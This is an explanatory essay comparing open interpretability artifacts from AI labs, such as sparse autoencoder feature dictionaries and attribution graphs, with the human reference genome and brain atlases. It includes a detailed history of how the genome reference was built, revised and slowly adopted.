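# What brain atlases and reference genomes suggest about open interpretability releases from AI labs

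## Scientific references and open interpretability artifacts

A scientific reference is a shared map, sequence or dataset that researchers in a field compare new observations to. The human reference genome, probably the best-known one in biology, is a standard DNA sequence that provides coordinates for human genes and for the places where people's DNA differs. In neuroscience, brain atlases provide coordinates for positions in the brain. Many also include a parcellation, which divides the brain into named regions.

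AI companies and their partners now publish material about neural networks that resembles these references. It comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it gives its outputs. An interpretability artifact is a published object for studying a network's insides, such as a list of its internal patterns, a set of labels or an analysis program. Some artifacts come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Outsiders can make the fullest use of artifacts that describe open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If researchers start to treat these artifacts as references, they may be able to learn from the history of genomes and atlases what benefits and mistakes to expect. The cases differ considerably in several respects, which limits how much researchers can infer from that history.

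### What a reference supplies

*Is it time to change the reference genome?* (Ballouz, Dobin and Gillis, 2019) places the gene for p53, a protein that helps to suppress tumours, at positions 7,666,487 to 7,689,465 on chromosome 17 in a version of the reference called GRCh38.p12. These numbers count letters along one assembled sequence. Another person's chromosome 17 may have extra or missing letters before the gene, so counting along that person's own DNA would probably give different numbers. Laboratories therefore match what they have sequenced to the shared reference and report its numbers. This shared numbering is a coordinate system, and it lets different laboratories report the same place in the same way only if they all state which version they used.

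Gene databases also rely on the reference's coordinates, attaching names to stretches of the sequence. Geneticists use the reference as the baseline for comparison. They write REF for the reference's letter at a position and ALT for an alternative, so a "variant" is a difference from this one sequence, not necessarily from what most people carry. Researchers also reuse the sequence itself as data. They use it as a scaffold when they assemble a new genome, and they match RNA fragments to it to find out which genes are active in a tissue.

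Ballouz and colleagues contrast the genome with the kilogram. Until May 2019, a block of platinum-iridium in France defined the kilogram, so if the block lost a few atoms, the measured mass of everything else changed. Physicists then redefined the unit through Planck's constant, which does not wear out. No constant of nature can define a genome, so geneticists have to choose between a single sample and some average or sampling of many. GRCh38 is close to a single sample because one donor supplied most of it. Ballouz and colleagues therefore call it a type specimen, an individual that stands for a whole kind whether or not it is typical.

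DNA fragments that resemble the reference genome match it more readily than fragments that differ from it, which causes an error geneticists call reference bias. Replacing the reference takes a lot of work because databases, gene annotations and browsing software all use its numbering. A reference therefore needs a steward, a body that maintains it, corrects it and decides on new versions.

### Activations, features and superposition

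A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it processes each piece, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer, and these numbers are its activations. Each list is a vector, which represents a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In the simplest case, each entry is the output of one artificial neuron.

Researchers first hoped to find a separate neuron for each concept, such as one that responded only to cats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview by the blogger Scott Alexander, recounts how that hope failed and gives a simplified example of what researchers found instead. Neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so using pairs adds no capacity, but a hundred neurons form 4,950. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more concepts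 than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

Geometrically, a feature is a direction in the space of activations that appears to represent one concept or pattern. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles, which is enough when only a few concepts occur at the same time. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3.0 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and called the result a "rough conceptual map".

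### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the procedure as follows.

1. The encoder takes an activation vector x with n entries, multiplies it by a matrix W_enc and adds a constant vector b_enc. This produces M scores, where M is much larger than n.
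2. A rule σ sets most of the scores to zero. In the version that Lieberum and colleagues use, each entry has its own learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged. The surviving list is f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the surviving entries: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one direction, so rebuilding means adding up a few directions in the amounts that f specifies.
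4. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of active entries, through the loss L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the number of non-zero entries in f multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. Training adjusts the matrices, constants and thresholds until the loss is low on average. The resulting list of directions is the feature dictionary.

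Consider an example with two neurons and three directions, which are (1, 0) for Hebrew text, (0, 1) for legal language and (0.6, 0.8) for nutrition statements. The constants are zero, and the encoder scores a vector by multiplying its entries by those of each direction and adding the products. The activation vector (1, 2) then gets the scores 1, 2 and 2.2. If every threshold is 2.1, only the third score exceeds it, so f = (0, 0, 2.2). The decoder reconstructs the vector as 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The two entries are off by 0.32 and 0.24, so the squared error is 0.1024 + 0.0576 = 0.16. One entry of f is active, so with λ = 0.5 the loss is 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.66.

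Thresholds of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 let the first two scores through and block the third. Then f = (1, 2, 0), the decoder rebuilds (1, 2) exactly, and the loss is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Training would favour the single-entry solution over this one, and a researcher would read the passage as a nutrition statement. With λ = 0.1, however, the loss is 0.26 for the single entry and 0.2 for the two entries, so training would favour the two entries, and the researcher would read the passage as legal language with some Hebrew. The activation vector is the same in both cases, so the choice of λ determines what it appears to contain.

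Real training also learns the directions, from billions of pieces of text, so λ affects which features the dictionary contains. Lieberum and colleagues released several autoencoders for each location in the network, at different levels of sparsity, and they note that researchers have no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality. They also call the learned directions "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model itself presumably uses. Earlier papers mostly used "feature" for both, which is convenient but hides the question of whether the learned directions match the model's concepts.

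Researchers have since built other artifacts on the same idea. A transcoder learns to produce the output of one of the model's computing steps from that step's input, again using a few active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the original steps with transcoders to create a "replacement model" whose features they could follow from layer to layer. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led to one output on one prompt. Its nodes include active features, and its lines show how strongly each node contributes to the next. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges that the graph reveals those steps only partially.

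### Who compares interpretability with the Human Genome Project

Sequoia Capital's July 2025 podcast *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* makes the comparison most plainly. Eric Ho, chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire, said the company wanted to shape networks deliberately, as a gardener shapes a bonsai. Roelof Botha, one of the hosts, replied that this sounded like a parallel to the Human Genome Project, the public effort behind the human reference sequence. Ho agreed and added, "We think about that analogy a lot."

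Botha's parallel was with reading DNA and then editing it. Scientists first learn the building blocks of life, then use tools such as CRISPR to cure diseases or alter crops. Neither Botha nor Ho mentioned common coordinates, a baseline or public data in that exchange. The conversation is therefore decent evidence that people in the industry hope to read networks in order to change them, but weak evidence that anyone there regards a feature dictionary as a reference in the geneticist's sense. Ho also has a company to promote, and admitted being "very biased" about whether researchers can understand these models.

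Neuroscientists make the comparison in the stricter sense. Ed Lein of the Allen Institute, which builds brain atlases, told Drug Discovery and Development that the genome project had produced an official version that the community accepts, and that many of the same ideas apply to a reference of brain cell types.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped start the field, has tried several biological comparisons without settling on one. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah compares a network's weights, its trained parameters, to DNA. The note also compares neurons to genes, because both can have several unrelated effects, and features to genes, because training seems to select among features. Each comparison has some merit, but together they leave open which part of a network would correspond to the sequence that the genome project read. Olah warns readers to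 take the analogies with a big grain of salt.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah instead compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the network's parameters as the program file. This comparison makes a shared reference seem less natural, because someone who reverse-engineers a program produces notes on that program, and nobody expects its memory addresses to mean anything in another one.

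Nathan Labenz raised a more direct objection in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with two Goodfire researchers. He argued that genes and proteins are real things, whereas features look like approximations. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, suspected that biologists have plenty of corner cases in which it is unclear what counts as a gene, but granted that the gene is a good way to divide up the world. He attributed the difficulty with features to two gaps. The first is between the model and the autoencoder's approximation of it, which better training can narrow. The second is between a feature and its label. An experiment on a feature may surprise a researcher only because someone, or more often another language model, mislabeled it. McGrath thinks researchers can narrow both gaps a great deal.

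In the same episode, Dan Balsam, also of Goodfire, compares the autoencoder to an early microscope, which suggests a more modest role for a public release. McGrath says that microscopists once had to make their own lenses and that it is better to buy them. Similarly, a lab that downloads a finished autoencoder doesn't have to train its own, whether or not anyone adopts the autoencoder's features as common coordinates.

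The closest thing in interpretability to the p53 address is older than these dictionaries. In another note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah writes that a circle of collaborators all know 4c:447 as a car detector. The label refers to neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Olah describes thousands of such neurons as shared "footholds" that make the rest of the network much easier to explore. They serve as a reference, with coordinates, names and findings that others can build on. But the address of neuron 4c:447 is fixed by the network's own file, so nobody had to train a second network to obtain it.

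### Where the comparison is weak

The Human Genome Project had to piece together a sequence that no machine could read from end to end. In a neural network, as Olah points out, researchers can already see every connection and its strength, record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, and return to the same neurons later. In this sense interpretability starts where the genome project finished. But researchers still lack an account of what the numbers do. A feature dictionary is therefore more like the genome's annotation, which identifies the genes and what they are for, than like its sequence. Annotation leaves more room for judgement, so the histories of how scientists named things and drew borders may apply better to interpretability than the history of sequencing.

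Anyone with a network's file can copy it exactly, so two laboratories that download the same open-weight model study identical objects, unlike two neuroscientists with two mice. Research on a single model therefore needs no type specimen and avoids errors that come from differences between individuals. Those errors return when a researcher moves to a second model. The p53 address is useful for practically everyone because humans inherit nearly the same arrangement of genes. Separately trained networks have no such inheritance, so a feature's number in one dictionary identifies nothing in another network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several ways in which components might still correspond, including absolute position (always the third layer, for example) and relative position (somewhere in the middle layers). Olah gives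 some reason for optimism, reporting that the same features form repeatedly across networks, though some of the largest vision networks seem to split one detector into several finer ones.

Consulting or revising the reference genome doesn't change human DNA, but an AI company can change the model that its map describes. This may help, since a company could in principle train a model to be easier to interpret. It can also make the map obsolete. Alexander considers researchers who find the direction that represents cats and then penalise the model during training for using it. If the concept still helps the model with its task, training will tend to move it to another direction, and the old direction will no longer identify it.

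Models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic presented its 2024 map of Claude 3.0 Sonnet as a look inside its current, state-of-the-art model family. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues described Claude 3.5 Haiku as a frontier model. Later that year, an overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, called it "then-frontier", and many of Astral Codex Ten's 2026 examples come from the newer Claude Mythos Preview. It takes years of use to justify the work of making a reference, and the most capable models do not stay in use that long. A reference for an older, smaller model could last, because researchers still study some of them. The Neuronpedia overview, for example, compares types of transcoder on GPT-2, a model from 2019, much as geneticists still study the fruit fly. But findings about such a model may not hold for the models that people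 actually use.

The most serious difference is probably that a feature dictionary is itself the output of a trained model. Its contents depend on choices unrelated to the network under study, such as the number λ and the training data. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks trained on data from individual cells, compared autoencoders trained on different data while keeping the network under study the same. Those trained on several tissues raised the biological coherence of the results by 16 percentage points. Alexander reports that different teams' maps of the same AI disagreed.

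The tool may sometimes destroy the structure researchers want to find. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task do not seem to recover the helix and instead show something like a lookup table of particular sums. The replacement models are also imperfect. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer network chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on half of their test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right without high confidence. They caution that the mechanisms may differ even where the outputs agree.

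Geneticists face part of this problem, since the reference genome also reflects a particular process applied to particular samples. But a geneticist who doubts a stretch of the reference can sequence the DNA again. The nearest equivalent for a dictionary is to disturb a feature and see whether the model responds as expected, and two dictionaries that divide the same activations differently could both pass that test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool, but a tool can be valuable without being stable enough for a whole field to base its names and coordinates on it.

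### What different kinds of evidence can establish

These differences weaken some historical lessons more than others. Free, well-organised data probably influences which problems scientists take up and which they drop in much the same way whether it describes DNA or activations. Findings about how often a reference produces wrong answers carry over less easily, because they depend on the details of that reference.

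Archival history, which draws on letters, project reports and successive versions of a reference, can show who made a choice and what they knew at the time, but not what the field would have done after a different choice. Natural experiments come closer to showing this by using an outside event, such as a change in access rules, as a substitute for random assignment. They can estimate the effects of open materials, at least for the materials and years studied. In laboratory games, researchers decide which maps players receive, so they can isolate the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data already exist even when better findings probably lie elsewhere. However, people playing an hour-long game may not choose as scientists do when planning their careers.

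Measurement studies quantify errors such as reference bias, typically by running the same data against different references. They measure the error precisely but provide little evidence of how it changed anyone's research. For AI, the release record shows what companies have published and for which models. Download counts provide some evidence of use, but hardly any of whether that use led to discoveries. Controlled tests, in which researchers train several dictionaries on one network or check features against known answers, bear most directly on whether a dictionary could serve as a reference at all. Written rules, such as licences and data-sharing agreements, show who has the right to change or withdraw a reference, but not whether anyone has exercised that right.

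## Archival history: how the human reference genome was built and revised

The US government launched the Human Genome Project in 1990. It took 13 years and cost around $3 billion. Its leaders eventually planned to assemble the sequence from many people's DNA, but about 70 percent of the version in use today comes from one man, identified only as RP11. Much of what the public knows about how this happened comes from *Haunting the Human Genome Project*, a 2024 investigation published by Undark. It is based on more than 100 emails, letters and other documents from the project's archive, and on interviews with many of the people who ran the project.

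### Why the project wanted many donors

The project's laboratories worked from clone libraries. Technicians made each library by cutting a person's DNA into fragments of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 letters and putting each fragment into a bacterium, which copied the fragment as it multiplied. The project could then send identical sets of fragments to laboratories around the world, which read different parts and fitted the overlapping pieces together.

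In the spring of 1996, project members learned that several DNA libraries came from people who had not given informed consent, and that no ethics board had reviewed them. One source was apparently the body of someone who had died by suicide at 19. Relatives had donated the body for scientific use but had not specifically agreed to this project. Some of the DNA was rumoured to come from the project's scientists. Pieter de Jong, who built libraries at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York, has since told Undark that four of the early libraries came from his own blood.

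Francis Collins, who led the project for the National Institutes of Health, and Aristides Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, decided to start again with new libraries. Under their new rules, the scientists would not know who the donors were, and the donors would not know for certain whether the project had used their DNA. The finished sequence would be a mosaic of several people, which would make it harder to identify a donor from the sequence and limit the harm if a name did come out. It would also weaken any donor's claim to own the result. Melvin Simon, who ran the cloning work at Caltech, apparently raised a worry about such claims in an email that June.

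These reasons mostly concern privacy, publicity and property. The plan for a mosaic came out of a consent scandal, and the documents Undark describes present it mainly as a protection for donors, although Robert Waterston, who headed one of the five main sequencing centres, recalled wanting a genome that represented everybody. The focus on protecting donors may explain why, when the plan ran into trouble two years later, the people involved took the problem to an ethics board and nobody seems to have asked how using a single donor would affect the science.

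### How RP11 became the main donor

On 23 March 1997 de Jong advertised in the Buffalo News for 20 volunteers. Ten men and ten women spoke to a genetic counsellor, signed a consent form and gave a few tablespoons of blood. The counsellor numbered the samples and kept no record of which number belonged to whom. De Jong then picked one male and one female sample at random.

Later descriptions sometimes blur this step. *Semi-automated assembly of high-quality diploid human reference genomes*, for example, calls the reference a combination of DNA from 20 anonymous volunteers. Twenty people gave blood in Buffalo, but most of them probably contributed nothing to the sequence. Ballouz and colleagues instead attribute 70 percent of the reference to one sample, 23 percent to ten others and 7 percent to more than 50 further sources.

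In the consent form, De Jong told each volunteer that "we expect that no more than 10%" of the eventual sequence would come from their DNA. At the time, he understood that the project would combine ten new libraries.

The male sample became the RP11 library, which covered nearly all of the genome with few gaps. Kazutoyo Osoegawa, the postdoctoral researcher who did most of the work, was good at getting large fragments out of a sample. Large fragments are easier to place on a map, and a laboratory needs fewer of them to cover the genome. De Jong's group began sending out copies of the library in August 1997, and more than a year later it had not finished the second of its planned libraries.

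By September 1998 the project's leaders were moving towards taking 60 to 90 percent of the sequence from a single library. Maynard Olson, who led one of the sequencing laboratories, described a "de facto drift" away from the mosaic. On 20 September Collins emailed colleagues that the wording of the consent form made him uneasy. He noted that the word "expect" did not strictly forbid a larger share, and asked, "how far can we push this?" Nobody knew which of the ten men was RP11, so the leaders could get fresh consent only by asking all ten and hoping that none objected.

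The next month Collins joined a conference call with de Jong and the chair of Roswell Park's ethics board. According to handwritten notes of the call, Collins said a 10 percent limit would devastate the project's momentum. Collins told Undark that the notes seemed correct, though he would have phrased it differently. Days later the board voted unanimously against trying to find the ten men. It reasoned that an expectation is not a guarantee, and that a search would be difficult and might expose RP11. It added that delay would itself be unethical, because so many people stood to benefit from a finished genome.

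Several of the ethicists and lawyers Undark consulted found this unconvincing. Hank Greely of Stanford pointed out that the 10 percent figure was a substantial part of the form's assurance that donors would stay anonymous. Paul Appelbaum of Columbia thought a reasonable person would have taken it as a statement of what the researchers intended to do. The board has a better case on actual harm. Anyone with a matching DNA sample could identify a donor from 7 percent of the sequence as easily as from 70 percent, so the larger share probably added little risk. Appelbaum replies that breaking a signed promise damages trust in research even if the donor is not harmed.

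The project published its draft in February 2001, and RP11 accounted for just over 74 percent of it. The paper's table named seven other libraries, each contributing between 1.6 and 4.3 percent. Four of these were made from de Jong's own DNA, which made up more than 9 percent of the draft, so two men supplied over four-fifths of the sequence. Six of the eight libraries in the table were among those that had caused the alarm in 1996, although the paper described its donors as anonymous people whom the project had chosen by a kind of lottery.

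### Technical difficulty or the race with Celera

People involved in the project disagree about why it gave up the mosaic. Collins and Eric Green, the director of the National Human Genome Research Institute when Undark interviewed the two together, stress the difficulty of blending libraries. Some people have long stretches of DNA that others lack, or have a different number of copies of them. If one fragment comes from a person with an extra stretch and the next from a person without it, the two may not join correctly. Collins said trying to fit ten people together would probably have produced many more errors. Green added that the project had already done more preparatory work on RP11 than on any other new library.

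Waterston remembers the blending problem as minor, because it affects only certain regions of the genome. He says the main reason was lack of time. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter launched the company that became Celera Genomics, and in June he and his colleagues pledged to sequence a human genome by 2001, four years before the public project's target. Project members worried that a company would own the first human genome and charge for it. "We got pretty panicky that we were going to lose this," Patrinos said. Waterston recalled that no other library was ready for the project to use. Two of the scientists who helped assess the libraries, John McPherson and Marco Marra, also remember a shortage of them. De Jong thinks that his later libraries were good too, but that the project could not wait for them.

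Collins rejects this explanation. He first told Undark that he didn't recall Celera adding to the urgency. He later said that everyone was aware of the company, but that it was "not the driving factor at all" in the decision to move quickly. He attributed that decision to the medical value of the sequence.

The dated documents fit Waterston's account better. Shortly after Venter's announcement, Phil Green, an investigator at a sequencing centre, wrote about the political advantages of publishing a year before Celera. In September 1998 the project moved its deadline up from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft by 2001. Collins's email about the consent form dates from the same month. Eric Green's point about preparation also depends partly on time, since having a library further along helps much more when there is a deadline.

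Still, later repairs to the reference show that the technical problem was real. *Evaluation of GRCh38 and de novo haploid genome assemblies* (Schneider, Graves-Lindsay and colleagues, 2017) describes a region of chromosome 10 where the project had joined fragments from two incompatible versions of the same stretch. This created a false gap and a false second copy of a region containing two genes. Curators had to remove about 200,000 letters to fix it. About half of the error corrections for one release of the reference (67 of 131) dealt with similarly mixed or expanded sequences. Using a single donor only reduces the problem, because everyone inherits one version of each chromosome from each parent, and a library contains fragments of both.

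Both explanations are probably partly right. Technical difficulty made a single library attractive, and the race explains why the project settled on one in the autumn of 1998, before it had alternatives. The project was also partly responsible for the shortage of libraries. That October, Simon and his collaborator Hiroaki Shizuya had finished a first Caltech library under the new rules and had the material for a second. But they told the Department of Energy that they were moving on to other research because they had heard there was no longer much interest in new libraries.

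Celera's genome, like the public project's, had a dominant donor. It came from five people, and Venter later revealed that he was the main one. The comparison can't show whether the race or the task of assembling human DNA led to this, because both projects faced both.

### From a sequence to a coordinate system

This history still matters because geneticists corrected the 2001 draft and built on it instead of replacing it with a better genome. According to *Semi-automated assembly*, the main sequence went from more than 150,000 gaps to 995. RP11's share hardly changed. Schneider and colleagues put it at about 70 percent in GRCh38, the 2013 version, roughly 1.5 percent lower than in the previous version.

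The reference lasted because other people's work came to depend on it. Gene databases, genome browsers and catalogues of human variation all came to use its numbering. Clinical laboratories look up a patient's variants by position and keep the results, sometimes for decades. But revisions easily disrupt the numbering. If a curator fills a gap near the start of a chromosome with 1,000 more letters than the old version allowed, every later position on that chromosome goes up by 1,000.

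Geneticists call each renumbered version a build. GRCh37, or build 37, dates from 2009, and GRCh38, or build 38, from December 2013. The same variant can have a different position in each. Factor V Leiden, for example, is a one-letter change in the F5 gene that raises the risk of blood clots. *Laboratory considerations for GRCh37 to GRCh38 reference genome transition* (Aggarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2025) gives its position on chromosome 1 as 169,519,049 in build 37 and 169,549,811 in build 38. The gene itself did not change, but revisions to the sequence earlier on the chromosome added a net 30,762 positions.

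The reference letter at that position also changed. Build 37 had a T, which raises the risk of clots, so software that lists differences from the reference would miss a patient with two copies of the T and flag a patient with none. Build 38 has a C, so the same software now reports the T. This is an improvement, but a laboratory that had written a special rule for Build 37 would have to find and remove that rule.

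The Genome Reference Consortium, which maintains the sequence, knew that renumbering was disruptive, so from build 37 onwards it published many corrections as patches. These are separate pieces of sequence that leave the chromosomes and their numbering unchanged. The consortium issued 13 sets of patches for build 37 between 2009 and 2013. But Schneider and colleagues report that few people used the patches, because common file formats and programs could not handle the duplicate versions they introduce. The patches also contained only some of the consortium's corrections. Users needed a new build to get the rest, and build 38 resolved about 1,000 reported problems at once.

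The same pattern has continued. Folland, Monahan and colleagues (2026), in *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*, count 254 patches to build 38, the latest from 2022, and note that many analyses leave them out. They add that laboratories combine the main sequence with different sets of extra pieces, which makes results harder to reproduce. As of their May 2026 review, the consortium had not renumbered the genome for more than twelve years.

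### Why laboratories stayed with build 37

Many laboratories did not move to build 38 when it came out. Geneticists at Children's Mercy, a hospital in Kansas City, surveyed about two dozen clinical laboratories and reported in 2021 that only 7 percent (about two laboratories) had moved and 54 percent had no plans to. The most common reason was that the benefits did not seem worth the time and money. The sample is small, but later sources also describe slow adoption. *GREGoR*, a 2024 overview of a research programme on rare diseases, reports that many clinical laboratories still used build 37. Folland and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many research and diagnostic laboratories still used it.

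This is partly because fast, cheap sequencing became widely available during the years of build 37, so many clinical laboratories designed and tested their software on it. Before switching, a laboratory has to show that the new setup still finds the variants it should. In their guidance for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, Aggarwal and colleagues say that clinical laboratories are unlikely to have a ready-made plan for this. They recommend looking at every variant the software reports, not just the clinically important ones, because a change of reference can cause rare errors.

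Laboratories also had reason to wait until the databases they used supported build 38. To judge whether a variant might cause a rare disease, geneticists check how common it is in the general population, often in a database called gnomAD. But gnomAD did not offer data aligned to build 38 until late 2019, six years after the build appeared. Until then, a laboratory that switched would have lost direct use of one of its main tools. gnomAD's managers had their own reason to wait, because they would have to reprocess an enormous number of genomes for a reference that many of their users had not adopted. *GREGoR* attributes much of the delay to this kind of gap in databases and software.

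"Liftover" programs convert the old positions by formula, which takes less work than reprocessing the data. They work for most of the genome. *The International Genome Sample Resource (IGSR) collection*, which describes data from a large survey of human variation called the 1000 Genomes Project, warns that some regions have no match in the other build and that converted results differ from those of a fresh analysis. For this reason, researchers realigned all the project's data and published the realignment in 2017.

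In 2016 The Pathologist's *Behind the Curve* predicted that laboratories would resist switching as long as they thought it cost more than using outdated data. For a single laboratory, that calculation was often reasonable. Lansdon, Cadieux-Dion and Herriges compared the builds in 2022 in *Clinical Validation of Genome Reference Consortium Human Build 38* and found improvements but only a few clinically significant changes. Build 38 also introduced new errors, including false duplicates of three medically relevant genes, which laboratories have to mask.

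Staying on an older build can still harm individual patients. *Re-Analysis on GRCh38 with the MANE Select Transcript* (2026) describes patients with primary ciliary dyskinesia, an inherited disease that damages the airways, whose doctors reached a genetic diagnosis only after moving the analysis to build 38. The doctors also switched to a newer standard description of the gene, so the change of build may not fully explain the diagnoses. Laboratories can't know in advance how many such patients they have, so they can easily overlook this harm when budgeting for a move to the new build.

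Aggarwal and colleagues advise that some or all of a laboratory's systems may have to support both build 37 and build 38 "potentially indefinitely". A laboratory may need to compare a child's result on build 38 with a parent's old report on build 37, or to reissue a report from years ago.

### A sequence without gaps

Even build 38 left out about 8 percent of the genome. Most of the missing DNA is repetitive, and the standard sequencing machines of the 2000s and 2010s read only 50 to 300 letters at a time. If a repeat is much longer than that, a short piece from inside it could belong in many places, and software can't tell which. This problem was worst in the centromeres, the narrow parts of chromosomes that matter when cells divide. In build 37, each centromere was a gap of 3 million letters. Build 38 filled these gaps with computer models of the sequence, but curators had partly inferred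 the order of the repeats.

The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, named after the ends of chromosomes, closed the gaps in 2022. It used machines that read far longer pieces of DNA, long enough to span many repeats. To avoid mixing two versions of each chromosome, it sequenced CHM13, a cell line from a hydatidiform mole. This is a failed pregnancy in which a sperm fertilises an egg that has no DNA of its own and the sperm's chromosomes are then duplicated, so the two copies of each chromosome are practically identical. According to Folland and colleagues, the resulting sequence, T2T-CHM13, adds almost 200 million letters to build 38 and includes 1,956 new predicted genes, 140 of which resemble genes known to code for proteins.

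The choice of CHM13 gives some support to what Collins and Green say about 1998. The team had no close rival and much better machines, but still preferred to work from a single, unusually simple genome. The choice also makes the most complete reference of 2022 an even clearer type specimen than build 38. The original cell line had no Y chromosome, so researchers had to add one from another source.

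Folland and colleagues report that rare-disease researchers have made limited use of T2T-CHM13. Several widely used programs do not support it, and no population database of gnomAD's size uses its coordinates. Their review describes three studies in which T2T-CHM13 helped researchers locate large chromosomal rearrangements that they could not resolve with build 38. But older methods had already found those rearrangements, so nobody has shown how many additional patients would get a diagnosis. Laboratories that were reluctant to move from build 37 to build 38, a smaller change, have little reason to adopt T2T-CHM13 any sooner.

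### From one genome to a graph of many

A complete sequence of one person still leaves out DNA that only other people have. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium, which began work in 2019, therefore set out to replace the single sequence with a pangenome, which combines many genomes in a graph. The graph has one segment where everyone's DNA is the same and splits into alternatives where people differ, before joining up again. Each person's two sets of chromosomes are two paths through the graph. A laboratory can compare a new patient's DNA with all the paths and match each piece to the one it most resembles.

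The first draft of the human pangenome reference appeared in May 2023 with genomes from 47 people. *A draft human pangenome reference* (2023) reports that it added 119 million letters to build 38 and cut errors in finding small variants by 34 percent. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium's *HPRC Data Release 2* (2025) followed in May 2025 with more than 200 people, and *HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) described the finished set of 230 in July 2026.

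Unlike de Jong, the consortium picked most of its new donors with a computer program. Lucas and colleagues wrote the program to search through people whose DNA had already been sequenced by cheaper methods, and to repeatedly choose whoever would add the largest number of common variants not yet in the collection. They then tested the result on about 440,000 participants in All of Us, a large US health study. The first draft contained 92 percent of the small variants that are common in that group, and the second contains over 99 percent. The test is less informative about variants that are common elsewhere but rare in the United States.

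The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium's *Release Timeline* schedules a stable third release, with more than 350 genomes, for the summer of 2026. The American Society of Human Genetics advertised a workshop on its data and tools, *The Human Pangenome Release 3* (2026), for 24 October, but this doesn't prove that the release is out. The consortium's *Data* page still advises researchers to use the first release where parts of the second are missing.

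Assigning coordinates is harder in a graph because build 38 has no numbers for positions in stretches of DNA that only some people have. Lucas and colleagues find that the typical person in their collection has about 79,000 single-letter differences in such stretches, along with tens of thousands of small insertions and deletions. They propose two numbering systems, one of which keeps an existing reference and its numbering unchanged and adds numbered pieces for whatever it lacks. Other researchers match DNA to the graph and then translate the matches back to positions in build 38 so that their older programs can read them.

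### Consensus or graph

In 2019, Ballouz and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, a consensus genome that would keep a single sequence but put the most common letter at every position. They found that about two million of the reference's letters are the less common version, many because the main donor happened to have them. A consensus genome would have a clear meaning, since "variant" would mean "uncommon". Anyone could recalculate it as new data came in, or calculate a separate one for a particular population. When they built one from 1000 Genomes Project data, the number of places where a typical person has two copies of a non-reference letter fell from about 1.5 million to about 0.5 million.

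The main attraction is that laboratories could keep their software. This version of a consensus would also keep the existing coordinates, because replacing one letter with another doesn't change the number of letters. But as with factor V Leiden, changing a single reference letter can reverse what a program reports, and a consensus would change the letter at about two million positions. Clinical laboratories would have to validate their systems again, which is much of the reason they were reluctant to adopt build 38.

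There is also the scientific objection that a consensus can contain combinations of letters that few people, or none, have, because the most common letter at one position may rarely occur with the most common letter at the next. Ballouz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing longer blocks of sequence instead of single letters. In build 38, the Genome Reference Consortium instead took stretches patched together from different versions, in several regions that matter for immunity, and replaced them with one version from a single mole cell line so that the reference would show DNA that people actually have.

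The case for a graph rests mainly on large differences between genomes. Changing individual letters in the reference cannot represent a long stretch of DNA that the reference lacks. Ballouz and colleagues themselves cite an assembly of African genomes in which about 300 million letters had no counterpart in build 38. In principle, a consensus could add a long stretch that most people have, but it would have to leave out one that 30 percent have, which a graph can include.

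Ballouz and colleagues, however, warned that genome graphs would be hard to fit into existing software, that they would be hard to read on a screen, and that it would be hard to persuade people to use them. So far they have been right. Folland and colleagues write that most programs for graphs can only recognise variants the graph already contains, a serious limitation when a new variant may be causing a patient's disease. In one study they review, researchers built a graph that included the genomes of patients with rare diseases, examined 287 patients and made one new diagnosis.

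A graph reference describes human DNA better than a consensus sequence does, and the field has put its money and effort into graphs since 2019. Ordinary laboratories would probably have adopted a consensus sequence sooner. Neither has replaced build 38, and the graph's designers have had to support build 38's coordinates.

### What one archive can establish

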